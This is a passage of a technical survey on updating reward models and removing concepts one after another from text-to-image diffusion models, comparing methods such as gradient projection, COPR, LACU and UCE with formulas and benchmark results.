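A developer who uses reinforcement learning must also keep the reward model, the network that scores the generator's pictures, up to date. HPSv3, a reward model from 2025, was trained mostly on pictures from older generators. During further training, the generator's pictures for a given prompt also become more alike, and HPSv3's scores for them differ less. *HPSv3++* gives one example in which the standard deviation of these scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

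If training continues against a reward model that can no longer tell good pictures from bad, the score may rise while the pictures get worse, which is called reward over-optimisation. *HPSv3++* gives a clear example, in which researchers trained the generator FLUX.1-dev against HPSv3 for 500 steps. The score from HPSv2, an older preference model, rose at every check, from 0.277 to 0.329. GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement, rose from 0.870 to 0.893 by step 200 and then fell to 0.825. A developer watching only HPSv2 would have thought the last 300 steps were an improvement. The researchers set $\beta$ to zero for this generator, so the objective contained no penalty for moving away from the reference.

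They updated the reward model in two stages. To collect new data, they used Qwen-Image, a more capable generator, to make six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for appearance and once for faithfulness to the prompt. About 212,000 pairs remained after cleaning.

Training only on these could make the reward model forget its earlier judgements. So at each step of the first stage the program computes two gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how the loss changes with each weight. $g_{\text{new}}$ comes from a batch of new pairs and $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a batch of the old ones. If their inner product is positive, the two sets of pairs call for compatible changes and the program uses $g_{\text{new}}$ as it is. Otherwise it removes the conflicting component:

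$$g_{\text{proj}}=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

Suppose the network had two weights, with $g_{\text{new}}=(1,-1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}}=(0,1)$. The inner product is −1, so the gradients conflict, and

$$g_{\text{proj}}=(1,-1)-\frac{-1}{1}(0,1)=(1,0)$$

Training moves weights against the gradient. The new pairs call for a higher second weight and the old pairs for a lower one, so the projection leaves that weight alone. The first weight still changes as the new pairs require. (Concept-removal methods can apply the same operation to the generator itself.)

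The protection holds only for small steps and only for the old pairs in the batch. The developer must also have kept the old data, in this case 285,000 pairs. The whole first stage takes only about two hours on eight H200 processors.

The following figures show how often each version agreed with people about which picture was better:

| Reward model | Old test pairs | New pairs, appearance | New pairs, faithfulness |
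|---|---|---|---|
| Original HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 moved to a newer base network | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After training with projection | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After the second stage | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

Training with projection started from the second row. It lowered accuracy on the old pairs by 1.1 points and raised it by 7.5 and 12.4 on the new ones. The gain on appearance over the original HPSv3 is only 0.2 points, because moving to the newer base network had lost 7.3. The researchers report no run without the projection, so these figures can't show how much it helped preserve accuracy on the old pairs.

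The second stage brought larger gains. The researchers gave the reward model two more inputs, an estimate of how capable the generator is and how far its training has progressed. They then trained it on pictures without human labels to spread its scores further apart and to rank pictures from different generators. Many older preference datasets also pair pictures from different generators, so some of the ten-point rise on the old test may come from recognising the stronger generator. That would help less when every picture comes from the same generator.

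The new reward model reduced over-optimisation. After 500 steps of training against it, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.903 on GenEval, whereas the old reward model had lowered its score to 0.825. SDXL fell from 0.869 to 0.831 with the new reward model and to 0.803 with the old. However, the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well picture and prompt match, fell further on FLUX.1-dev with the new reward model (from 0.271 to 0.246) than with the old (to 0.263). Twelve people compared the results on Qwen-Image for 100 prompts and chose the picture from the new reward model 77.5 per cent of the time.

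The researchers also concede that aggressive settings make both reward models easier to exploit, and that the visible difference between the two shrinks under gentler settings. Updating the reward model probably lets useful training continue for longer, but the developer still has to decide when to stop.

### Replaying a little of the old data

Gradient projection used the entire old preference dataset as its reference. Earlier work on language models used much less. In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-7B on three tasks in turn: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and completing film reviews in a positive tone. They kept 1 per cent of the earlier preference data and mixed it into each new task. For a dataset of 850,000 pairs, that would be about 8,500.

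With so few examples the model can easily overfit. As a second paper with the same short title, *COPR* (2024), explains, DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer every time a pair comes round again. The COPR method gives each old pair a fixed target instead. It takes the latest model as its reference and converts people's ranking of the answers into evenly spaced scores. For two answers these are 0.5 and −0.5. If the model found both equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, the target share for the better answer is

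$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}}\approx 0.73$$

When the pair reappears during a later task, training moves the model back towards 73 per cent and does not push it to 100.

After training on all three tasks, the COPR model averaged 0.863 on automatic preference scores that run from 0 to 1, compared with 0.848 for DPO with the same replay. Its scores on the earlier tasks had risen by an average of 0.006 since it learned them, while DPO's had dropped by 0.026. A variant that drew the scores from a bell curve had a drop of 0.021, nearly as large as DPO's.

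In the second paper, the evidence that COPR reduces forgetting looks weaker. With the default 5 per cent replay, COPR again had the higher average, 0.774 against 0.758, but it lost 0.029 on earlier tasks while DPO lost 0.024. Its advantage therefore seems to come from learning each task better initially. Cutting replay to 1 per cent lowered COPR's average only to 0.764, but raised its loss on earlier tasks to 0.041. Without the constraint on old preferences, the average was 0.700. Retraining on all the data each time gave about 0.786, so a small replay set recovered most of the benefit.

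These results are encouraging for anyone who can't keep or reuse all the old data. But COPR relies on computing the probability of each answer directly, which a language model can do. A diffusion model can only provide estimates based on its errors in predicting noise, so the fixed targets would be less reliable. The main experiments also used harmlessness data first and ordinary writing tasks afterward, so they test whether an early safety preference survives later training, but not what happens when a new safety rule is added.

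### Stretching a few human judgements

There may be little preference data for a new norm. He et al. started with 50,000 human comparisons from Pick-a-Pic v2, about 6 per cent of that dataset, and had the image generator label the rest of its training data.

They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on the human pairs with Diffusion-DPO. In each later round, the model drew eight pictures for each of 10,000 to 20,000 new prompts. They scored each picture by how much lower the latest model's error in predicting noise was than the original model's, averaged over ten random draws of noise. They then paired the best and worst of the eight pictures for each prompt and mixed these new pairs with human ones for the next round of training.

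So the original model serves as the fixed point for scoring, while the latest model is the reference for training. He and colleagues ran three such rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two on SDXL. They measured the results with ImageReward and PickScore, two networks that predict human preferences:

| Version | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
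| Unmodified | −0.013 | 20.62 | 0.689 | 22.13 |
| 50,000 human pairs only | 0.072 | 20.80 | 0.871 | 22.40 |
| The same, plus self-labelled rounds | 0.233 | 21.00 | 0.984 | 22.51 |
| Diffusion-DPO on about 800,000 human pairs | 0.206 | 21.07 | 0.934 | 22.59 |

The self-labelled rounds clearly helped. He and colleagues say their method surpasses training on the full dataset. It does on ImageReward, but it scores slightly lower on PickScore with both models. All these scores are automatic, so human judges would make the comparison more convincing.

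The danger is that the same model draws the pictures, scores them and learns from the scores. If its scores favour garish colours, the most garish of the eight pictures becomes the "best", and the next version favours them more strongly. The human pairs are the only outside correction. When He and colleagues left them out, pictures from different random starting points began to look alike, the model's scores for its own pairs became inflated, and its labels became less accurate. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore was 20.89 after the first round. After the second, it was 20.86 without human pairs and 20.95 with them. ImageReward still rose without human pairs, from 0.114 to 0.156, but it reached 0.173 with them. He and colleagues call the drop significant, though on these numbers the damage by that point was modest.

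Self-labelling can only extend preferences that are already in the human pairs. A model trained on votes for attractive pictures would rank eight undressed pictures of the same woman by how attractive they were, and later rounds would reinforce that ranking. A developer with a new safety rule therefore has to collect human pairs about it first. People should also check a sample of the model's own labels in every round, especially for pictures close to the limit of what the rule allows.

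## Removing concepts one after another by fine-tuning

Preference training needs pairs of pictures, and it makes banned pictures rarer without ruling them out. When a request names an artist's style or a celebrity, for example, developers can instead train the model to treat that name as if it meant something harmless. This usually works well the first time, but repeating it ten or twelve times, each time on the already updated model, can leave the model unable to draw anything recognisable.

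### Redirecting a name to an anchor

Concept Ablation, which Kumari and colleagues published in 2023, is a widely used method of this kind. The developer picks a target, say "Van Gogh", and an anchor, the harmless concept that will take its place, say "painting". The model draws pictures for anchor prompts such as "a painting of a cat", and the program adds noise to them. The network then estimates the noise twice, once with the anchor prompt $y_a$ and once with the same prompt rewritten to name the target, $y^*$. Leaving out a weighting by noise level, the loss is

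$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y^*))-\text{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y_a))\right]\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient". The program treats the anchor's estimate as fixed, so training pulls the target's estimate towards it. Once the two estimates agree at every noise level, the prompt "a cat by Van Gogh" goes through the same denoising steps as "a painting of a cat" and produces the same sort of picture. The developer needs no pictures by Van Gogh for this training.

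The anchor determines what users get instead of the concept they asked for, and how much the removal damages other concepts. The further apart the model's estimates for the target and anchor are at the start, the more the weights have to change, and the more that change affects other concepts.

A fixed anchor can also interfere with later requests. Suppose a developer redirects "apple" to "orange", the standard anchor for fruit, and someone then asks for oranges to be removed. With the same anchor, the second removal redirects "orange" to itself and has no effect. Even with a new anchor, prompts for apples may still produce oranges, because the second removal trains the model only on prompts that name oranges.

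Removing even one concept can make a model worse at drawing others. In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, George, Murata and colleagues (2025) ran Concept Ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Before the removal, the model drew the requested concept correctly 89 per cent of the time. After one removal, the target was missing from 95 per cent of the pictures that should no longer show it. The model still drew unrelated concepts correctly 84 per cent of the time, but closely related ones only 73 per cent.

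### Forgetting as a continual-learning problem

A developer who removes a concept wants the network to retain everything else it has learned. Research on continual learning had already produced methods for this, and in 2023 Heng and Soh adapted them to text-to-image generators in *Continual Learning for Forgetting in Deep Generative Models*. Their technique lets the user specify how the model should forget, for instance which pictures should replace those of a celebrity. They applied it to Stable Diffusion with deepfakes in mind.

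Selective Amnesia trains the model to generate substitute pictures when prompted with a celebrity's name. To preserve the model's other concepts, it also replays pictures the model generated and adds the penalty from elastic weight consolidation.

The analogy with continual learning is imperfect. A network that learns a new task starts without the new skill. Before a removal, however, as Lee and colleagues point out, the model has already learned both the concept it should lose and the ones it should keep, and it stores them in the same weights. This makes interference more likely.

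### Twelve removals in a row

Lee and colleagues based their experiments on *UnlearnCanvas*, a 2024 benchmark whose creators thought that existing tests of removal could give incomplete or biased results. The benchmark supplies their fine-tuned checkpoint and the classifiers that recognise its styles and objects. Before any removal, the checkpoint draws all 80 concepts with more than 98 per cent accuracy, so later failures are easy to attribute to the removals.

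Lee and colleagues drew up a random series of 12 styles to remove and a separate series of 12 objects. They never removed another 12 styles and the remaining eight objects, which they used to test what the model kept. Every test prompt used the template "A {object} image in {style} style", and the model generated five pictures for each combination. A removed style had 40 test pictures, five for each of the eight objects, and a removed object had 60.

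They reported three scores after each request:

- unlearning accuracy, the share of pictures for all concepts removed so far in which the classifier doesn't find the concept;
- in-domain retention, the share of correct pictures for retained concepts of the same kind, such as other styles after the removal of a style;
- cross-domain retention, the same for concepts of the other kind, such as objects after the removal of a style.

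With Concept Ablation, unlearning accuracy and both retention scores were high after one removal. As the requests continued, unlearning accuracy stayed high but both retention scores fell steeply. By the twelfth request, the model no longer generated meaningful pictures. Retention also fell when Lee and colleagues removed concepts in sequence with EraseDiff or Sculpting Memory, a 2025 refinement of Concept Ablation that adds a mask that changes during training.

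Once a model has collapsed, its high unlearning accuracy can't show whether the earlier bans would have held in a model that still worked.

### Distance from the original weights

The smaller drift under joint removal, which starts again from the original weights, could simply have come from shorter training. Lee and colleagues' first comparison was uneven. They had given every sequential removal a default number of training steps, but stopped the joint removal as soon as unlearning accuracy reached 99 per cent. So they repeated the experiment with the same stopping rule for both, checking every 100 steps:

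| Concepts removed | Total steps, one after another | Steps for one joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 1,300 |
| 6 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

At six concepts, both approaches had used 2,100 steps, but the sequential weights had drifted much further, so longer training alone doesn't explain the extra drift.

The table also gives an idea of how much fine-tuning it takes to start again for every request. The six joint removals add up to 5,600 steps, against 2,100 for the sequential ones, and the sixth request alone takes 2,100 steps where the sequential method needs 200 more. Lee and colleagues call joint removal prohibitively expensive, because the total grows faster than the number of requests. That seems too strong for short series. An operator with half a dozen requests could run 5,600 steps of fine-tuning, which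 is far less work than retraining, and would get a better model. The objection is stronger when there are hundreds of requests.

The argument that drift causes collapse also rests on the inequality that bounds the loss on retained concepts by the distance the weights have moved. Lee and colleagues tried to show that this distance is the part of the inequality that matters. They estimated the curvature of the retention loss by nudging the weights in random directions and measuring how much the gradient changed per unit of distance. In an early version of their paper, the estimate was 0.004 for the smallest nudges and 0.027 for the largest. The later version repeated the test on several models and again found that curvature was low near the starting weights and higher further out. So the loss seems fairly flat around the original model.

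This supports a weaker conclusion than they draw. The inequality comes from a second-order approximation, which is reliable only near the original weights, but the collapse happens after the weights have moved a long way. Random nudges are also a poor guide to the worst case. The curvature term refers to the steepest direction, and in a network with hundreds of millions of weights, a random nudge almost never points that way. A removal might, because it isn't random. The improvement in retention when Lee and colleagues applied the remedies that restrict changes to the weights is better evidence.

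Another of their experiments shows why it is risky to limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights. They moved the weights gradually along a straight line from the original model to one that had lost a concept. For most of the way, the pictures of the concept looked unchanged and the classifier recognised nearly all of them. Recognition then dropped abruptly to zero, at a point that differed between concepts. A penalty that stops the weights just short of that point would leave the concept intact. If the weights stop only just beyond it, a small shift back towards the original model might restore the concept, and later training for other purposes can cause such a shift.

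### Three ways to limit the drift

The simplest remedy adds a penalty on the size of the change. For the $n$-th request, Lee and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta,c_n)+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{n-1}\rVert$$

where $c_n$ is the new concept to remove and $\theta_{n-1}$ are the weights after the previous request. They tried two ways of measuring the change. The L2 norm discourages large changes to any one weight, while the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, tends to leave most weights exactly where they were. Both measure distance from the latest model, so the penalty doesn't work against the earlier bans. But it limits each step and not the total. Twelve small moves in the same direction still add up to a large one.

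Selective fine-tuning limits which weights may change. Before each removal, the program scores every weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the removal loss:

$$I_i=\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{unlearn}}}{\partial\theta_i}\,\theta_i\right|$$

The product is a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores only 0.02. The program trains the highest-scoring few per cent and freezes the rest. It therefore changes the weights that matter most to the unwanted concept, whereas developers in ordinary continual learning often train the weights that matter least to old tasks. The score doesn't measure whether the same weights also matter to retained concepts.

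Model merging avoids the chain of updates altogether. The developer removes each concept separately from a copy of the original model and then combines the results. Each copy yields a task vector, the difference between its weights and the original ones. Lee and colleagues combined these with TIES merging, a method from Yadav and colleagues (2023) for reducing conflicts between task vectors. It has three stages:

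1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining positive changes and the remaining negative ones, and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average the changes that go in the chosen direction, ignoring zeros, and add the result to the original weight.

Suppose three removals change the same weight by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. The positive changes total 0.4, which outweighs the negative change of 0.2, so TIES averages only the positive changes and raises the weight by 0.2. A plain average of all three would raise it by less than 0.07. Lee and colleagues describe only the trimming and averaging, so it isn't clear how closely they followed the middle stage.

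The separately trained copies and the merged model all stay close to the original weights. Merging would also let a developer withdraw one ban by leaving out its task vector and merging the others again. But averaging can shrink the change that a removal depends on, so a removal that worked alone might fail after merging, given the abrupt threshold described above. The developer must also keep the original weights and a task vector for every request.

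All three remedies reduced drift and improved both kinds of retention, and merging had the best retention overall. All three worked better across domains than within a domain. For example, after one style was removed, the model retained objects better than other styles.

### Projecting the update away from nearby concepts

To find out which styles suffer most, Lee and colleagues removed only "Abstractionism" and tested the 12 held-out styles. They compared how well the model retained each style with how similar the style's text embedding (the vector that the text encoder produces for its name) was to that of "Abstractionism". The correlation was −0.63, so the model usually drew styles with more similar embeddings worse after the removal. Similarity accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation, and the result comes from 12 styles and one removal.

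The damage occurs through cross-attention, which turns a concept's embedding $E(c)$ into the key $W_KE(c)$ and the value $W_VE(c)$. Both operations are linear, so two concepts with similar embeddings get similar keys and values, and a change to $W_K$ that moves one concept's key tends to move the other's. In the experiment, the correlation between similarity and the change in a style's keys and values was 0.84.

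Lee and colleagues therefore remove from each update the part that would affect neighbouring concepts. A language model suggests concepts related to the target, and the program keeps those with similar embeddings. Let $C$ be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of these $M$ neighbours. For a gradient $g$, the program computes

$$P=C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top,\qquad g'=(I-P)\,g$$

$P$ projects $g$ onto the span of the neighbours' embeddings, and subtracting this projection from $g$ gives $g'$. Since $g'^\top c = 0$ for any neighbour's embedding $c$, a small step along $g'$ does not change that neighbour's keys and values.

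Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with the target at (0.8, 0.6) and its one neighbour at (1, 0). For a one-word prompt, the gradient for each row of $W_K$ is a multiple of the target's embedding, so let $g=(0.8,0.6)$. Without projection, a step of size 1 changes the target's key by $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$ and the neighbour's by 0.8. With projection, $g'=(0,0.6)$, so the same step changes the target's key by 0.36 and leaves the neighbour's unchanged.

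The removal therefore becomes weaker as well as safer. If the target's embedding lies entirely within the space spanned by its neighbours, the gradient becomes zero and updating the key and value matrices can't remove the target at all. A long list of neighbours makes this more likely. The calculation also treats each concept as a single word with a fixed embedding. In a real prompt, CLIP's vector for a word depends on the words before it, so protecting "Impressionism" on its own may not fully protect it in a longer description.

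Projection gave the best in-domain retention of all the remedies, for both styles and objects. When objects were removed one after another, its cross-domain retention was slightly below that of selective fine-tuning and merging. Combining projection with either selective fine-tuning or the L1 penalty gave a higher harmonic mean of the three scores than any of these methods alone. The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. The benefit of combining was modest after one removal and grew with each further removal.

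Lee and colleagues have the language model propose the neighbours from the target alone, without assuming that the developer knows in advance which concepts to test for retention. This setup is realistic for a deployed model, but a neighbour that the language model doesn't propose gets no protection.

### A separate anchor for every prompt

George and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, attribute part of the problem to the anchor, the concept that replaces the forgotten one. If a model must forget apples, "orange" is a reasonable substitute in a fruit bowl but not for the logo on a laptop. Using the same substitute for every prompt changes the model more than necessary, and those changes accumulate as more concepts are removed. (The first version of their paper, from December 2025, was titled *Distill, Forget, Repeat*.)

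Their method, Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning (LACU), chooses a substitute for each prompt. A language model writes 100 prompts that contain the unwanted concept and rewrites each one ten ways, leaving out the concept but keeping the scene. "A sliced apple on a wooden cutting board" might become "a sliced red fruit on a wooden cutting board". For the laptop, the rewrite might mention "a tech company logo".

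The program then picks the rewrite that the generator already treats most like the original prompt. It feeds both prompts to the network with the same noisy inputs and compares the noise estimates:

$$d(p_a,p_b)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_k,t_k,\tau(p_a))-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_k,t_k,\tau(p_b))\right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the model after the previous request, and $z_k$ is a noisy input with noise level $t_k$. George and colleagues call $d$ the score-prediction distance. They compare prompts inside the generator, whereas Lee and colleagues compared text embeddings. Two prompts with similar embeddings can still produce different pictures. The program recomputes the distances before every removal, because each removal changes how the model responds to prompts. Recomputing them also handles the case where an old anchor becomes the next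 target.

To save time, George and colleagues build the noisy inputs from random numbers instead of real or generated pictures. The network therefore receives essentially pure noise, even at noise levels where its input would normally be a nearly finished picture. They argue that this does no harm because only the ranking of the candidates matters, and report that the choices matched those from a slower method in most cases.

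During training, the old model acts as a frozen teacher. The new model learns to give, for the prompt about the apple, the estimate that the teacher gives for the chosen rewrite:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=\left\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(p_f))-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,\tau(p_m))\right\rVert_2^2$$

where $p_f$ is the prompt with the unwanted concept and $p_m$ is its rewrite. The noisy input $z_t$ comes from a picture that the teacher drew for $p_f$.

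A second part of the loss protects related concepts. A language model lists them, the program ranks them by score-prediction distance, and the ten nearest supply prompts for replay. This part trains the new model to match the teacher's estimates for these prompts and for some random ones, added for broader coverage. A third part is the L2 penalty on the distance from the previous weights. Each removal takes 250 to 350 training steps, or about an hour on three H100 processors.

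Choosing the nearest rewrite can work against removing the concept, because a rewrite that still makes the generator draw an apple would have a distance close to zero and be chosen. The method depends on the language model to keep such rewrites out of the list, and the model may well fail to exclude "a tech company logo" on a silver laptop.

The results are consistent with that worry. After ten removals on Stable Diffusion 1.5, variants of LACU differed as follows:

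| Way of choosing substitutes and neighbours | Removed concepts absent | Related concepts correct | Unrelated concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 86% | 41% | 55% |
| Language model's own choice | 95% | 60% | 76% |
| CLIP similarity | 90% | 61% | 78% |
| Score-prediction distance | 92% | 74% | 87% |

Score-prediction distance preserved the most, but the language model's own choice of substitutes removed the unwanted concepts a little more reliably. The variants seem to differ in both substitutes and replay neighbours, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

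Replay is important for preserving related concepts. After ten removals, the model drew them correctly only 39 per cent of the time with the weight penalty but no replay, 61 per cent with replay but no penalty, and 74 per cent with both. Unrelated concepts depended less on either, at 78 per cent without replay and 85 per cent without the penalty. George and colleagues also tried simple templates in place of the language model. Accuracy on related concepts was then higher, at 81 per cent, but when the model was asked for a removed concept, only 85 per cent of its pictures were free of that concept.

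### Ten removals by different methods

George and colleagues compared LACU with a dozen existing methods and variants on the same ten concepts. These were celebrities (Brad Pitt, Lionel Messi), characters (Pikachu, Spiderman, Mickey Mouse), objects (golf ball, apple, banana) and styles (Van Gogh, cartoon). Every method started from the same Stable Diffusion 1.5 checkpoint, and the results are averages over five random orders of the concepts. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, judged each image by answering yes-or-no questions about its content. With other judges, the main results changed by at most two points.

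Besides Concept Ablation and Sculpting Memory, the comparison included three methods relevant to the trade-off between removing some concepts and preserving others. ESD, from Gandikota and colleagues, is a fine-tuning method, used here in the variant that trains only cross-attention. AGE, from Bui and colleagues, chooses an anchor suited to each target but gives neighbouring concepts no separate protection. DUGE, from Thakral and colleagues, was designed to remove concepts one after another. George and colleagues group it with methods that protect the model's general abilities through replay, a frozen teacher or limits on the weights.

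In the table, "gone" is the percentage of pictures without the removed concept, and the other columns give the percentage of correct pictures for retained concepts.

| Method | Gone, after 1 | Related, after 1 | Unrelated, after 1 | Gone, after 10 | Related, after 10 | Unrelated, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 99 | 55 | 77 | 96 | 9 | 8 |
| AGE | 99 | 49 | 82 | 99 | 15 | 23 |
| Concept Ablation | 95 | 73 | 84 | 90 | 34 | 34 |
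| Gradient projection | 99 | 68 | 85 | 83 | 61 | 71 |
| DUGE | 96 | 70 | 85 | 74 | 62 | 73 |
| Sculpting Memory | 96 | 70 | 84 | 73 | 58 | 67 |
| LACU | 99 | 84 | 89 | 90 | 72 | 87 |

The methods perform fairly similarly after one removal, at least on unrelated concepts, but very differently after ten. ESD and AGE still keep the removed concepts out of their pictures, but they have lost most of their ability to generate other concepts. DUGE and Sculpting Memory preserve much more of that ability, but about a quarter of their pictures for removed concepts still show those concepts, which is little better than no removal for a celebrity who has demanded a takedown.

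Gradient projection falls between these groups. It retains nearly twice as much of related concepts as Concept Ablation does, and more than twice as much of unrelated ones. But it leaves removed concepts in 17 per cent of pictures, compared with 10 per cent for Concept Ablation, perhaps because the projection discards part of the gradient needed for removal.

LACU has the best balance in this test by a wide margin. General ability hardly suffers, at 87 per cent compared with the original model's 89. But one in ten pictures generated for a removed concept still shows it, compared with one in a hundred after a single removal. It is unclear from the averages whether early removals wore off or later targets were harder to remove, though both are plausible. George and colleagues say that styles are harder to remove than objects or people because so many pictures share a style's features.

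Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model still follows the rest of the prompt. When a user asks for an apple on a wooden board, a good removal takes away the apple and keeps the board. George and colleagues measured this with the CLIP score on prompts that name a removed concept. The original model scored 32.6. After ten removals, DUGE scored 30.7, LACU 29.1 and Concept Ablation 22.8. Some of DUGE's score may come from pictures that still contain the removed concept, because they match the prompt more closely.

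### Why the studies disagree

The two main studies report opposite results for Sculpting Memory. Lee and colleagues found that it kept removing concepts but lost the ability to draw others, while George and colleagues found that it kept much of that ability but became worse at removal. Both results might be right for their own settings, since the tests differ in almost every way.

Lee and colleagues started from a checkpoint fine-tuned on the 80 concepts in their benchmark and removed either 12 styles or 12 objects. All their prompts followed one template, and the classifiers were trained on the same dataset as the checkpoint. They counted concepts of the same kind (style or object) as related, however different they looked. George and colleagues used the ordinary version 1.5 and a mixture of people, characters, objects and styles, with varied prompts and a general-purpose judge. They chose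 related concepts that were close to the removed one, such as Impressionism for Van Gogh. A retention score of 60 per cent in one study therefore can't be compared with the same score in the other. The strength of a removal also depends on settings such as the number of training steps, which researchers have to choose themselves when they test a rival's method.

Other studies find the same problem but don't settle which remedy is best. Han, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Concepts Removal in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, report that existing methods work poorly when removals continue over time. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) presents sample pictures from a series of six style removals: abstractionism, Byzantine, cartoon, cold-warm, ukiyo-e and Van Gogh. Other styles and ordinary objects appear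 to survive all six removals. However, this is half as many removals as Lee and colleagues attempted, and sample pictures can't show how often a method fails.

Both main studies use versions of Stable Diffusion built around the same kind of denoising network. Lee and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the difficulties compound in the same way in newer transformer-based generators, or how a long series of removals affects resistance to deliberate attempts to recover a concept. George and colleagues expect that a deployed model may need hundreds or thousands of removals over its lifetime, but they tested only ten, and Lee and colleagues tested twelve. Researchers who edit the weights directly, however, have compared methods over 100 edits.

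## Removing concepts one after another by direct weight edits

Fine-tuning reaches the new weights through hundreds of small steps, but if a developer changes only the cross-attention matrices that multiply the text embeddings, a formula gives the new weights directly. Such an edit takes seconds, so researchers have been able to test a hundred in a row. After those edits, most methods had either ruined the model or erased the concepts it was supposed to keep.

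### Solving for the new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, UCE. The developer writes two lists: $E$, the concepts to change, and $P$, the concepts to keep. Each concept has a text vector $c$. For every concept in $E$ the developer also chooses a new output $v^*$. To remove a concept, this is the anchor's output, $v_i^*=W_{\text{old}}\,c_*$. The new matrix $W$ minimises

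$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The left sum measures how far the targets still are from their anchors, and the right sum measures how much the edit disturbs the concepts to keep. The program does this separately for each key and value matrix.

Since the objective is a sum of squares, its minimum lies where the derivative is zero, and solving for that point gives

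$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the program must invert a 768 × 768 matrix. This matrix is built only from text vectors, so the same inverse works for all 32 key and value matrices. The program generates no images and takes no training steps. In practice, developers add a small penalty term. *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that this term guarantees that the inverse exists.

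The same formula handles other updates if the developer changes $v^*$. To reduce nudity, the developer sets $v^*$ to the output for an empty prompt. To make pictures of doctors less uniformly male, the program adds a little of the output for "female" and checks sample pictures, repeating until the gender mix is right. It then moves "doctor" to the list of concepts to keep, so that edits to other professions can't undo the change. Gandikota and colleagues removed styles, made 35 professions less gender-biased and reduced nudity in a single edit. On a scale where 0 means an even gender split, the professions scored 0.27, compared with 0.22 when edited without the other changes and 0.67 in the original model.

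They also tested how many of 1,000 artists one edit could remove, listing the rest as concepts to keep. The CLIP score on ordinary captions was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 after removing 100 artists, 21.1 after 500 and 16.8 after all 1,000. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. But the list of artists to keep shrank at the same time, from 900 to 500 to none, so either change could explain the drop in score.

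When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to remove single objects without listing anything to keep, a classifier recognised the other objects about as often as before. George and colleagues had less success. After one removal, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew unrelated concepts correctly only 39 per cent of the time, and after ten removals in a row, only 5 per cent. The two teams removed different concepts and may have set the method up differently, so these results don't show which outcome is more typical.

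### Editing only where the listed concepts aren't

UCE adds its two kinds of error together, so it allows some damage to the concepts it should keep if that makes the removal more complete. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, try to prevent that damage by confining the edit to directions in the space of text vectors that none of the listed concepts use. If the columns of $C_0$ are the vectors of the listed concepts, SPEED builds a projection matrix $P$ (not the list above) with $PC_0=0$ and applies $\Delta P$ in place of the edit $\Delta$. The outputs of the listed concepts then stay the same, because $(\Delta P)C_0=0$. A long list leaves few free directions, and 768 independent vectors would leave none. SPEED therefore drops concepts that a trial edit hardly affects and adds slight variations of the others. It also keeps the outputs of the empty prompt and of the marker that begins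 every prompt unchanged. If there is still too little room, it treats nearly unused directions as free, which makes the protection approximate.

This method is similar to the gradient projection of Lee and colleagues, but it applies to the finished edit rather than to each training step. Neither method directly protects anything outside its list.

### How small side effects add up

Suppose that text vectors have only three numbers and that $W$ is the identity matrix, so each concept's output equals its text vector. Let $e_1=(1,0,0)$ and $e_2=(0,1,0)$ be two celebrities, and let $e_3=(0,0,1)$ be the anchor "person". The smallest edit that redirects $e_1$ to the anchor is

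$$\Delta_1=(e_3-e_1)\,e_1^\top$$

and a later request for $e_2$ gives $\Delta_2=(e_3-e_2)\,e_2^\top$. Both removals work perfectly. The edited matrix turns either name into "person" and leaves "person" alone.

An unlisted prompt $c=(0.5,0.5,b)$ has something in common with both names. Its output changes by

$$(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)\,c=0.5\,(-1,0,1)+0.5\,(0,-1,1)=(-0.5,-0.5,1)$$

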